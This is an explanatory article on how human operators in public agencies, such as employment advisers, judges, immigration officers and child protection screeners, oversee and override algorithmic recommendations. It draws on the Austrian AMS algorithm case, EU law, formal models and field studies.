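# How human operators in public agencies balance practical and strategic values when they oversee automated decisions

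## Who decides, and what each person is trying to achieve

Public agencies in many countries use software to help decide individual cases, such as which unemployed people get a training course, which families a child protection office investigates, and how a court sentences an offender. These automated decision systems use recorded data to predict something about a person, then recommend or make a decision. When the system only recommends, an agency employee, called the operator, reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision.

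The operator's job is harder than catching the software's mistakes, which is how legislators and managers tend to see it. She has to make a good decision for the person whose case she is handling, within the hours and budget she has, and also carry out aims that a legislature or head office set for the whole population. Often one decision meets all of these demands. When none does, the operator has to resolve the conflict.

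### One case in an employment service

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) follows a case through an employment service. The service holds data on a jobseeker, such as age, gender and care duties. An algorithm uses the data to make a prediction, such as the probability that this person finds work within three months. It then uses the prediction and population statistics to recommend a measure, such as a place on a funded course. The operator, an expert on the labour market but not on the software, reviews the recommendation and decides. The operator may also consider information the algorithm didn't have, such as the impression the jobseeker makes in an interview. That impression may improve the decision, or it may be prejudice. The outcome then depends on both the measure and the person's circumstances.

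Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing a real system of this kind in 2016. The Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), or labour market opportunities assistance system, was known in the press as the AMS algorithm. The country's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), described in a judgment how it worked. AMAS computed the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a set number of days within a set future period. It used ten inputs: age group, gender, nationality by country group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the state of the regional labour market, and how long the person's case with AMS had been open.

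AMAS sorted jobseekers by that probability into three groups, with high, medium and low chances. The group affected what help they could get, but AMAS did not pick a course for anyone. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press report on a later ruling, AMS aimed to place the high group in jobs quickly and offered the medium group intensive support from its whole range of services. People in the low group could use 90 to 95 per cent of the measures, but not the expensive specialist training.

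In an invented case, a 54-year-old bookbinder has been out of work for a year and has been looking after her father. AMAS puts her in the low group. In the interview, her adviser (the AMS title for the operator) learns that her sister has taken over their father's care and that a nearby firm would hire her if she retrained for its payroll office. The retraining is long and expensive, and it isn't available to the low group, but moving her to the medium group would give her access.

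The adviser could do that. AMAS left out motivation, the capacity for self-help, addiction, debt and housing, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof noted, and it recorded education at only three levels. Advisers had to interview the jobseeker before deciding on an assessment, and they could correct the computed value. PPC Land reports that the software could not then overwrite the correction. An adviser who doubted a result could read a generated explanation of it or ask a designated colleague in the regional office to check whether it was plausible. If a jobseeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment of her chances, the adviser had to record this in the support agreement.

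All of this describes instructions and software functions. AMS piloted AMAS from the end of 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for its advisers on 1 January 2021, but never did. The rules establish what an adviser was allowed to do, but they are poor evidence of how often an adviser with a full waiting room would have gone against the computed group.

### Two roles and two kinds of value

The strategic decision-maker, who may be a politician, a regulator or a senior manager, chooses the system and the goals it should serve. In Austria, parliament and the management of AMS, the employment service, shared this role. Parliament wrote the service's statutory aims, and management commissioned the algorithm and tied each group to a level of support. The operators were the many advisers, each of whom saw only their own clients. Tschiatschek and colleagues compare this arrangement to a principal-agent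 problem in economics, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has different priorities and information.

Practical values concern whether a decision is right and workable in the case at hand. One is the client's present need. The bookbinder, for example, could get a job if she is given the course. Another is legal defensibility, since the adviser may have to justify the decision if the client complains.

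Strategic values are what the agency wants across the population and over time, such as lower unemployment or equal treatment of groups. Equal treatment might mean that women receive training as often as men with similar prospects. These values are properties of many decisions taken together, and Tschiatschek and colleagues accordingly define them as statistics of a society and the way those statistics change. An adviser who sees thirty clients a week cannot tell from those cases whether the country is moving in the intended direction.

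In the bookbinder's case, practical and strategic values may well lead to different decisions. The adviser sees a client who could probably get back into work with one course. AMS had reserved the most support for people with medium chances so that it could use its budget more efficiently. That plan would fail if every adviser moved every sympathetic case up a group, even though each correction might be sensible on its own. Working out how much such corrections change the overall result requires a formal model and data.

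The terms "practical" and "strategic" describe reasons for a decision, and anyone involved may act on either kind. An adviser may approve the bookbinder's course for a strategic reason, because she has noticed that older women rarely get one. A manager may close a course to the low group for a practical reason, because this year's money has run out. The Austrian statute, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof summarises it, requires AMS to observe thrift and economy, to place people as far as possible in jobs that match their wishes, and to see that groups at particular risk of unemployment get suitable support. These duties concern everyone who works there, advisers and managers alike.

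Tschiatschek and colleagues similarly conclude that the operator is to some extent a strategic and political decision-maker. They want agencies to set clear limits on what operators may change and to look into the reasons when an operator often departs from the recommendations. They also hold that only the strategic decision-maker should set long-term goals. Where an elected body chose the goals, there is a democratic argument for this, because the adviser was not elected. The argument is weaker where the goals conflict and the legislature has not ranked them. In the bookbinder's case, thrift conflicts with support for groups at risk, and the statute does not specify which should take priority. Unless management has settled the question by an instruction, the adviser has to choose.

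### Discretion

Discretion is the freedom that a rule or system leaves an employee to choose between decisions. The standard account of discretion in public services is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public and have considerable discretion in how they do so. He argued that their decisions and working routines add up to the policy that citizens actually get, whatever the legislature wrote. For example, a parliament may promise every jobseeker individual support, but if advisers have ten minutes for each person, jobseekers get only ten minutes of support.

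Lipsky did not think tighter rules could remove discretion. These employees face situations too varied for a rulebook to cover, many of which call for a judgement about a particular person. The goals of public services are also often vague or in conflict, and resources rarely match demand, so employees develop habits for coping with the pressure.

AMAS left the adviser's formal discretion intact. She could change a client's group, and she still had to choose among the measures open to that group. But she now had a number for the client's chances before she had formed her own view, and AMS's guidelines described that number as a starting point for the conversation. Accepting a number takes less effort than departing from it, particularly if the adviser has to give reasons for departing, so a system can shift decisions without taking any formal power away from the person who makes them.

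### A person the decision needs, and a person who may step in

People commonly use "human in the loop" for any of these arrangements, which hides a difference in what the human does. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose to distinguish the roles by cause and effect. A person is in the loop, or acts as a "gate", if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, or acts as a "switch", if the process produces decisions by default and the person can stop or change them. A compulsory signature is therefore a gate even if the official signs everything.

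Some operators make the final decision in every case. In Austria, for example, no jobseeker would have received a support agreement from AMAS alone. AMS also had people who reviewed decisions only after they took effect. Its offices tracked how often advisers changed the computed values, so that somebody could intervene where advisers were accepting every result without reviewing it themselves. A manager who reads these records can influence advisers' later decisions.

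One person can hold both positions in different processes. If the computed group stood until an adviser changed it, the adviser was a switch for the grouping and a gate for the support agreement. A case can't move until a gate acts, but it can move without any action from a switch.

### Why the law puts a person there

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that permit such decisions and contain suitable safeguards. The article is meant to protect people from the risks of automated judgements about them, including undetected errors and discrimination.

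The Austrian litigation was largely about Article 22. On 16 August 2020 the data protection authority banned AMAS from January 2021 unless AMS found a proper legal basis by then. It argued that the statute did not authorise this kind of profiling. It also argued that the advisers' final say was based on internal guidelines that no outsider could enforce, and that advisers might simply adopt the computed value because interviews were short. The federal administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, annulled the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and held that the advisers made the decisions in this case.

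In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when they consider loan applications. A low score led the bank to refuse in almost every case. The court held that computing a score is an automated decision if another party's action depends decisively on that score. Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this ruling to AMAS. It accepted that the employment statute allowed AMS to process the data to estimate a jobseeker's chances. But Article 22 could still apply even though advisers formally had the final say, because the computed value might be decisive in assigning a jobseeker to a group. The lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so the judges sent the case back.

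On 1 September 2025 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht ruled in favour of AMS for the second time. In PPC Land's translation, it called the advisers' role in the decision "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", and cited their training, the compulsory interview, their power to correct the value, and monitoring. The court saw no indication that advisers would treat the value as decisive, but it was assessing the system's design. AMAS had never been in compulsory use, so there was no record of how advisers used it in routine practice.

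AMAS no longer exists. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report, quotes the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, as saying that AMS deleted everything in the autumn of 2020, because the ban also covered storing the data, and that it will not revive the project. He valued the development work at around 2.5 million euros. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a database entry by the EU's agency for research on work, describes the ruling as supporting the tool's "continued use", although there was no tool left to use. It adds that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

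The second provision is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in public benefits, policing and the courts. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on them, and disregard or reverse an output. Baum and Laux argue that this differs in kind from Article 22 of the GDPR, which lawyers widely read as requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. On their analysis, Article 14 requires someone who is in a position to correct the system and is also prepared and able to intervene effectively. If they are right, an agency could satisfy Article 22 by having an adviser sign every case and still fall short of Article 14.

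The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

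## How operators' corrections change what a policy achieves

An adviser who moves a client up a group changes the support that client gets. When hundreds of advisers do this every week, the employment service may give its courses to different people than its managers intended. Tschiatschek and colleagues built a formal model of how such changes add up, derived two general statements from it, and ran three small experiments on a public dataset.

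### From a jobseeker's circumstances to a result

The model begins with a person's state, which is everything true of her at a given time, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The bookbinder's state includes her age and her year out of work, as well as her sister's help with their father and the fact that a firm would hire her after retraining.

Some of this reaches the algorithm as observed features, such as age and care duties. The rest makes up the hidden features. For example, nobody has entered the possible payroll job in the database, and the law may forbid the service to process facts such as race. The algorithm uses only the observed features to compute a prediction, say a 20 per cent chance of work within three months. It then turns the prediction into a recommended treatment, which can be any measure the service offers, or none. The operator considers the prediction, the recommendation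 and any hidden features she has learned about, and chooses the final treatment. That treatment and the person's current state together lead to the next state, which could be working at the payroll office or still looking for work. Outside events, such as a change in the law on care, also affect the next state, but the model leaves them out for simplicity.

Hidden features can affect the decision only through the operator. The model represents useful knowledge, such as the payroll job, and prejudice, such as a dislike of an accent, in the same way, because in both cases the final treatment depends on something the algorithm didn't have. An agency that sees only a log of overrides can't easily tell the two apart.

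Tschiatschek and colleagues use "treatment policy" to mean the rule that links people's features to the treatments they finally get. The strategic decision-maker chooses the algorithm, but the treatment policy determines how many women get courses and how far unemployment falls.

### Writing the agency's goals as a formula

The strategic decision-maker picks, from the algorithms available, the one with the highest value of

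$$F(\mathcal{A}) = g(\mathcal{A}) + w_1\rho_1(\mathcal{A}) + \dots + w_l\rho_l(\mathcal{A})$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is an algorithm and $g(\mathcal{A})$ measures how well it does its main job, such as getting people into work. Each $\rho_m(\mathcal{A})$ is a population statistic that represents a value, such as the change in women's unemployment. The weight $w_m$ sets how much that value matters relative to the others, and $l$ is the number of values. If a statistic measures something bad, its weight must be negative.

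Suppose a service gives an algorithm one point for each per cent of jobseekers it places, and subtracts half a point for each percentage point of difference between women's and men's access to courses. An algorithm that places 60 per cent with a gap of 10 percentage points scores 55. One that places 58 per cent with a gap of 2 percentage points scores 57, so the service should prefer it.

Few agencies write down a formula for what they want to achieve. Tschiatschek and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to articulate their values, and that a realistic objective might be more complicated than a weighted sum. They suggest asking the strategic decision-makers what their aims are and how much each matters, drafting an objective from the answers, and revising it until it fits. In Austria, somebody would have had to invent the weights, because the statute doesn't rank its aims.

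The formula scores an algorithm as if its recommendations were carried out. When operators make the decisions, the relevant quantity is $F(\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the treatment policy that results from the algorithm and the operators together.

The gap between $F(\mathcal{A})$ and $F(\pi)$ makes this a principal-agent problem. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, summarises the classic theory that delegation saves the principal's attention but is risky when the two parties' aims diverge and the agent's behaviour is hard to monitor. Both conditions hold in an employment service, where managers can't sit in on every interview. But the adviser's competing aim is often her client's welfare rather than her own gain. A bonus for following recommendations might restrain a selfish agent, but it would also discourage a conscientious adviser from acting on what she learned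 about the payroll job.

The operator lacks information too. Tschiatschek and colleagues imagine one who can predict perfectly whether training would get a person into work. If she thinks the agency only wants as many people in work as possible, she can set a threshold and train everyone above it. If the agency also wants to encourage certain groups to improve their qualifications, that threshold may be wrong, and she can't learn that from even perfect predictions. They therefore argue that operators need explanations of the combined effect of decisions and the expected change in society, as well as of the prediction and the recommendation.

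### Operators who can decide anything

According to the paper's Observation 1, a strategic decision-maker has no control over the realised values if operators are unconstrained, because they can then apply any treatment policy, including one that ignores the algorithm.

Kentucky's bail reform illustrates how far results can fall short of a plan when decision-makers can depart from it. From June 2011, the state recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants with a low or moderate risk score. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, full compliance would have raised these defendants' release rate by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4. Judges differed widely in how readily they released low-risk defendants.

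The recommendations still had an effect. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates it from the effect of the risk scores, which Kentucky's judges already had before the reform. Only low- and moderate-risk cases came with the new recommendation, so Albright compared how decisions changed in those cases and in high-risk cases, then looked at cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 per cent in the low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of that rise may have come from judges who began to consider the scores only when the new policy required it. Allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent for cases near the cut-off. These are relative increases, so many judges could still have been setting money bail against the recommendation.

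Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* explains that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. Kentucky's judges kept all their formal authority, but the people who wrote the recommendations gained some of the real authority. Observation 1 correctly describes what operators could do, but it is a poor prediction of what they will do.

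### Operators with a limited number of overrides

Suppose an agency lets operators override at most a fraction ε of an algorithm's recommendations. Even with this limit, according to Observation 2, a strategic decision-maker who ignores what the operators will do may choose the wrong algorithm by her own standard.

The proof is a single constructed case, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a service wants to know which jobseekers won't find work without training, so that it can train them all. Accuracy is its only goal. Algorithm 1 is right in 80 per cent of cases and algorithm 2 in 78 per cent, so the service buys algorithm 1.

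The service's operators may change 5 per cent of the recommendations. Many of algorithm 2's mistakes concern people whose care duties have just ended, which an adviser finds out in the interview. With that algorithm, the operators could use their whole allowance to correct mistakes and reach 83 per cent. Algorithm 1 makes its mistakes about people whose interviews reveal nothing useful, so the operators can't improve on its 80 per cent. The service has bought algorithm 1, which does better alone but worse once staff can make corrections. The same thing happens whenever the difference between the two algorithms is smaller than the allowance, ε, and the operators can use all of it to correct the weaker algorithm but can't correct the stronger one.

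This proof is narrower than the paper's general theme. The objective in it contains no value terms, and the operator helps. The agency loses because it failed to anticipate her good work, and nothing in the proof suggests that operators undermine strategic values. The proof also shows only that such a case can exist, not how common it is.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) examines teams in which a person either accepts a model's recommendation or solves the task herself. It describes models trained to maximise the team's expected benefit, given the effort of checking and the accuracy of both the person and the model. On several real datasets from high-stakes fields, the most accurate model did not always give the best combined performance.

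Even a small allowance for corrections can also seriously undermine a policy's values. Suppose an algorithm considers 1,000 jobseekers, half of them women, and recommends courses for 50 women and 50 men. Operators may change 5 per cent of the 1,000 recommendations, or 50. If they take courses from 25 women and give them to 25 men, they use all 50 changes, and women's share of the courses falls from half to a quarter. The cap looks strict because it is a percentage of all 1,000 cases, including the many jobseekers who were never going to get a course.

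Operators' prejudice can also change which algorithm is fairest. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) shows in a formal model that when a biased human makes the decision, leaving a protected characteristic such as gender out of the prediction may fail to reduce disparities and may even increase them. An adviser who believes that women do worse on courses might mark every woman down if she knows that the score ignores gender, but she has less reason to do so if the score already takes gender into account. In the paper's laboratory experiment, predictions that used gender-specific information reduced the average disparity between women and men. The theoretical result depends on particular assumptions about the data and the decision-maker, and the experiment covered only one prediction task. Still, an agency that removes gender from its algorithm to promote equal treatment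 can't assume that its advisers' decisions will become more equal.

### Choosing an algorithm without knowing the operators

Managers rarely know in advance what operators will do. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that they could plan for the worst. A manager would first give each algorithm a score:

$$W(\mathcal{A}) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi(\mathcal{A})} F(\pi)$$

$\Pi(\mathcal{A})$ contains every treatment policy that operators could produce with algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, so the score $W(\mathcal{A})$ is the value of $F$ under the worst of these. She would then choose the algorithm with the highest score.

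The table applies this to the two algorithms from the proof. Operators can again change 5 per cent of cases, and the figures are percentages of correct decisions.

| | Operators correct what they can | Operators change nothing | Operators add mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| Algorithm 2 | 83 | 78 | 73 |

The worst-case rule selects algorithm 1, because 75 is better than 73. The service made the same choice when it ignored its operators, and that choice is wrong if the advisers are competent. When accuracy is the only goal and the cap is the same for both algorithms, the worst case lowers both scores by five points and leaves their order unchanged. The rule becomes useful when the same number of overrides could do more harm with one algorithm than with another.

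A less pessimistic approach is to minimise the manager's largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between the result she gets and the best she could have got had she known what would happen. Her largest regret is 2 points if she buys algorithm 2, compared with 3 points if she buys algorithm 1 and the operators turn out to be good at correcting algorithm 2. She would therefore buy algorithm 2.

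*Delegation without Priors* (2026) applies the regret rule to the related question of how much discretion a principal should grant when she has no reliable probabilities for the circumstances her agent will face. In its model, the principal does best by setting the limits of discretion partly at random, which hedges against different circumstances. A public agency would find it hard to defend this to a client whose adviser had been randomly assigned narrow limits.

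An older result by the economist Bengt Holmström offers more practical guidance. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, summarises it as saying that an agent should have more discretion the closer her preferences are to the principal's. An agency could let advisers who share its aims override automated decisions more often, if it could identify them.

### Three experiments on housing data

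Tschiatschek and colleagues ran their experiments on the Boston housing dataset, which has 506 records and 13 features. They chose it because it is public and well known, and because most public employment datasets contain no information about individuals. No operators or clients took part. The task was to predict whether each record's home values were above or below the median. They treated two features, the proportion of Black residents and the property-tax rate, as sensitive attributes that should not influence the prediction.

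They trained a classifier, a model that sorts records into classes, by choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make this expression as large as possible:

$$L(\theta) - w_1\rho_1 - w_2\rho_2, \qquad \rho_j = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{i} d_i\,(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)\right|$$

The log-likelihood, $L(\theta)$, increases as the model fits the recorded outcomes better. The other two terms subtract a penalty for each sensitive attribute. In the penalty for attribute $j$, $x_{ij}$ is the attribute's value in record $i$, $\bar{x}_j$ is its average over all $n$ records, and $d_i$ is the model's decision on record $i$, which is 1 for the favourable class and 0 for the other. The penalty is zero when the attribute has the same average among records in the favourable class as in the whole dataset. This condition approximates demographic parity, in which groups receive a favourable decision at the same rate. For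 the 1,000 jobseekers above, with women coded as 1 and men as 0, the penalty would be zero before the operators' changes and 0.025 afterwards.

In the first experiment, the strategic decision-maker gave the race attribute a weight of 0.5 and the tax attribute a weight of 0.25. Classifiers with other weights represented operators with other values. A wide range of weights led to the same decisions in all but 1 per cent of cases, or about five records. The researchers interpreted this as a transfer of power, because an agency that tolerates even a few changed decisions leaves room for operators with quite different values.

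On a less worrying reading, if very different weights produce almost the same decisions, the choice of weights makes little difference to who gets what in these data. The experiment is better evidence that operators' values are hard to detect, because a handful of overrides is compatible with many sets of values. An agency would therefore struggle to identify the like-minded advisers who, according to Holmström's result, should get more discretion.

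The second experiment simulated operators who know their field well. The researchers changed a growing number of randomly chosen recommendations to match the recorded outcomes, and averaged the effect over 1,000 runs. The fairness statistics got worse as the number of corrections increased. The researchers attribute this to bias in the data. The penalty had weakened the link between race and predicted home value, but the recorded values still contained that link, so changing recommendations to match them brought it back. Similarly, if employers have been turning down older women, an adviser who accurately predicts whom employers will hire could steer courses away from those women.

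The researchers rescaled these statistics to run from 0 to 1, so the results show the direction of the effect but not how large it would be in practice. The effect also varied a great deal between runs with the same number of corrections. This means it matters which decisions operators change, and real operators don't pick them at random.

In the third experiment, the researchers divided the records into two groups by the race attribute, as though different operators served each group. They trained on 80 per cent of the data and tested three strategies on the rest. Lower fairness statistics are better, and the ± figures are standard errors.

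| Strategy | Race statistic | Tax statistic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise the objective for the whole population | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Correct some decisions locally to match the record | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Optimise the same objective separately in each subpopulation | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 |

Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that the global strategy offers the best trade-off, but these figures hardly support that. Separate optimisation was slightly more accurate and did better on race, though worse on tax. If the weights were again 0.5 and 0.25, the combined penalty would be about 4.2 for the global strategy and 3.9 for separate optimisation. The gaps between the two strategies, 0.71 on race and 0.48 on tax, exceed the individual standard errors, but not by enough to rule out chance. Most importantly, all three accuracies are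 close to the roughly 50% that a coin toss would achieve on a task that splits the records at the median. The experiment illustrates how local decisions might shift an overall result, but it does not measure whether they do so in a real agency.

### Two fair offices with an unfair total

The case for coordination doesn't depend on that experiment. Operators who each do well by their own clients may still miss the overall goal, because each sees only one part of the population, while a fairness statistic for the whole population compares people in different parts.

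Two hypothetical employment offices illustrate how operators' corrections change what a policy achieves. Each office gives courses to women and men at the same rate, but office B can afford three times as many courses as office A.

| | Women | Women given a course | Men | Men given a course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Office B | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
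| Both offices | 100 | 28 (28%) | 100 | 52 (52%) |

Both offices achieve demographic parity, yet overall men are almost twice as likely as women to get a course, because most of the women are clients of the office with fewer courses. An adviser in either office would not see this disparity in her own figures.

Computer scientists have proved general versions of this for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) proves that fair local models don't always produce a fair global one, and illustrates this with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each department disappears or reverses in the total. It also shows that the global disparity can't be large when the local disparities are small and the organisations have similar data. If each of the two offices had 50 women and 50 men,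 with rates of 20 per cent in one office and 60 per cent in the other, the overall rate would be 40 per cent for both sexes.

*Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) proves that overall fairness doesn't guarantee fairness in each part either. Suppose management tells the two offices to reach parity overall but leaves office A with 20 courses and office B with 60. Women and men must then get 40 courses each. Office A must therefore give all 20 of its courses to women, and office B must give a course to every one of its 20 women and to half of its 80 men. The men in office A would get no courses, and their advisers couldn't justify that to them.

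Management can solve this much more easily by giving each office 40 of the 80 courses. If both offices then treat women and men alike, 40 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men will get a course. Advisers can't make that change themselves, and better information wouldn't help them much while the budgets stay as they are, although Tschiatschek and colleagues propose showing operators running statistics on everyone's decisions.

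Management might also have a good reason to keep the budgets unequal. Office B could be in a town with many vacancies for people who complete a course, so money spent there would get more people into work. Demographic parity doesn't reflect such reasons. Someone has to decide how much weight to give parity relative to employment, and that decision is open to challenge.

### Whether the agency's goals should prevail

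The model measures success by the strategic decision-maker's objective. Tschiatschek and colleagues assume that she selects the algorithm best aligned with society's values, perhaps through an opinion poll or a representative's decision. If she does, an operator who lowers $F$ makes things worse. The assumption fails when an agency pursues a goal that the law doesn't permit.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk-assessment tool to help decide whether to detain people during immigration proceedings. Until 2017 the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option. Its officers kept their formal discretion, and the ABA Journal quotes an ICE spokesman as saying that deportation officers always make the final custody decision.

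Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent after ICE's risk assessment tool stopped recommending release. Officers followed recommendations to detain only slightly less often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's recommendation. Albright points out that ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the missing release recommendation may not explain the whole fall. Even so, ICE's management got much of what it wanted without taking the final decision away from its officers.

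In the model's terms, an officer who released a low-risk detainee was working against the agency's objective. But *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* notes that the immigration statute and regulations require ICE to make an individual custody determination in these cases. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a 2020 federal class action, detainees argued that the New York field office had a "No-Release Policy" that prevented officers from making such determinations. The court issued a preliminary injunction. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, which helped bring the case, the court ordered ICE to rescind the policy and assess whether each person was a flight risk or a danger. The order was provisional and concerned one office's practice, so it did not settle whether ICE could lawfully use the tool elsewhere.

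ICE's officers answered to two strategic decision-makers: the legislature, which required individual decisions, and the agency's management, which wanted far fewer releases. An override could therefore comply with the legislature's requirement and still count as a failure to management. The democratic argument for deferring to strategic decision-makers favours the legislature, because managers get their authority from the law.

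Operators' own values are still not a safe substitute. An adviser who thinks mothers should stay at home may also override recommendations, with no statute to support her. The ICE case is relatively easy because the law was specific about what officers had to do. The Austrian employment statute is less helpful because it doesn't rank its aims. An adviser who thinks management has put too much weight on thrift can't show that the law supports her, though management would have the same trouble defending its own weights.

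## Child protection workers and a score for long-term risk

Advisers in the Austrian employment service and detention officers at ICE could disagree with their managers about what the agency should aim for. Child protection workers and their managers largely agree that the agency should keep children safe, but they may differ over how far ahead to look. A worker who takes a report of neglect wants to know whether the child is in danger now, but in several US counties the score she sees predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home within the next two years.

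### The screening decision in Allegheny County

US agencies handle about four million reports of suspected child abuse or neglect a year and can't investigate all of them. A child may be harmed further if nobody visits, but an investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family that didn't need one. Workers call the choice between investigating and taking no further action "screening".

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener answers the hotline, searches public records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision, so she is the operator. Both see a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which the county introduced in August 2016. The score runs from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest) and draws on hundreds of items in the county's records. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*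 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) describes the score as information for workers to use alongside their clinical judgement.

The county has changed what the score predicts. Version 1 ran two models for each child, one predicting removal from home and the other predicting another report within two years if the county did not investigate this one. The screener saw only the highest score that any child received from either model. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives the example of two siblings who score 12 and 7 for removal and 15 and 11 for another report. The screener would see a 15, although neither child scored above 12 for removal.

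Version 2 followed in December 2018. The county dropped the second model because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A later county review, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), confirms that versions after the first have predicted only removal. The tool is still in use, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

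If the score is 18 or higher, the default is to investigate. Workers call this a mandatory screen-in, but a supervisor can override it by going through a separate process and writing down her reasons. The default seems to have affected decisions. The county built a model with LASSO, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reports that after the county introduced this model, children in the high-risk class became much more likely to be investigated in one broad category of reports, General Protective Services.

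Among children investigated after such reports, the share the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points, perhaps because the extra investigations more often found no need for services. But the county changed other policies and practices at the same time, and acceptance also fell in the other main category of reports, so the model may not explain the whole drop.

### A two-year forecast and a decision for today

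The tool's designers chose a long horizon because they expected workers to concentrate on the current allegation and wanted the score to make them consider the longer term as well. There is a good case for this, since a family may be the subject of six reports in three years, each too minor to justify a visit, and a screener who considers only today's call could dismiss them all.

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied how Allegheny's workers dealt with this. They visited the hotline office twice over two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. The workers explained their thinking aloud as they worked.

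Screeners and supervisors told the researchers that they based their decisions on evidence of immediate danger. One supervisor gave the example of a 15-year-old who is missing school. The tool may give him a high score because his family has a long record with public services, but she doesn't think truancy puts a boy his age at high risk. If she follows the score, an investigator visits the family over missed lessons, but otherwise she may overlook a household where things are slowly getting worse.

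Kawakami and colleagues found that a lack of trust in the tool only partly explained this disagreement. Managers had seen it as the cause, and in a 2018 interview a deputy director said that getting screeners to trust the score "is a process". But some workers rejected the idea of screening on long-term risk because they didn't consider it their job, and more training on the model's accuracy would hardly have changed their minds. Other workers were willing to consider long-term risk but didn't know how to combine it with what they had just heard on the phone. The county had given them no rule for how much a score of 16, for example, should count when the allegation was trivial.

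One screener raised a deeper objection to using removal as the target. Only the agency can remove a child, so its own involvement makes removal more likely. The model therefore predicts what the agency will do, which may differ from what will happen to the child. If investigators watch some families more closely and remove their children more readily as a result, a model trained on those records will give similar families higher scores. Removal is still a fairly strong sign of serious concern, and agencies' records contain few better outcomes to predict.

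### Four influences on whether workers followed the score

Kawakami and colleagues identified three influences besides the conflict over targets. One was the workers' knowledge of facts about a case that the model didn't take into account. In one case, the records the model used included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers attributed the high score to him and overrode it. In another, the score was low, but the workers chose to investigate because the caller described a worrying relative who was staying with the family. They were also wary of separated parents who repeatedly reported each other, since each report could raise the score even if the child was in no danger.

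Workers' beliefs about the tool also mattered. The county published detailed documentation for outsiders but told its staff little about the model, so that they could not adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work out how the model behaved by betting on what a score would be, or by running the tool with and without a family member. Many of their conclusions were right, such as that past reports and younger children raise a score. But they also believed that more people on a report meant a higher score, when in the model a larger number of children lowers it. A supervisor who discounts a high score because the family is large could therefore be correcting for an error the model doesn't make.

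The remaining influence was pressure from the agency. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often supervisors overrode the default, and some workers said they had investigated families against their own judgement to avoid seeming to ignore the tool.

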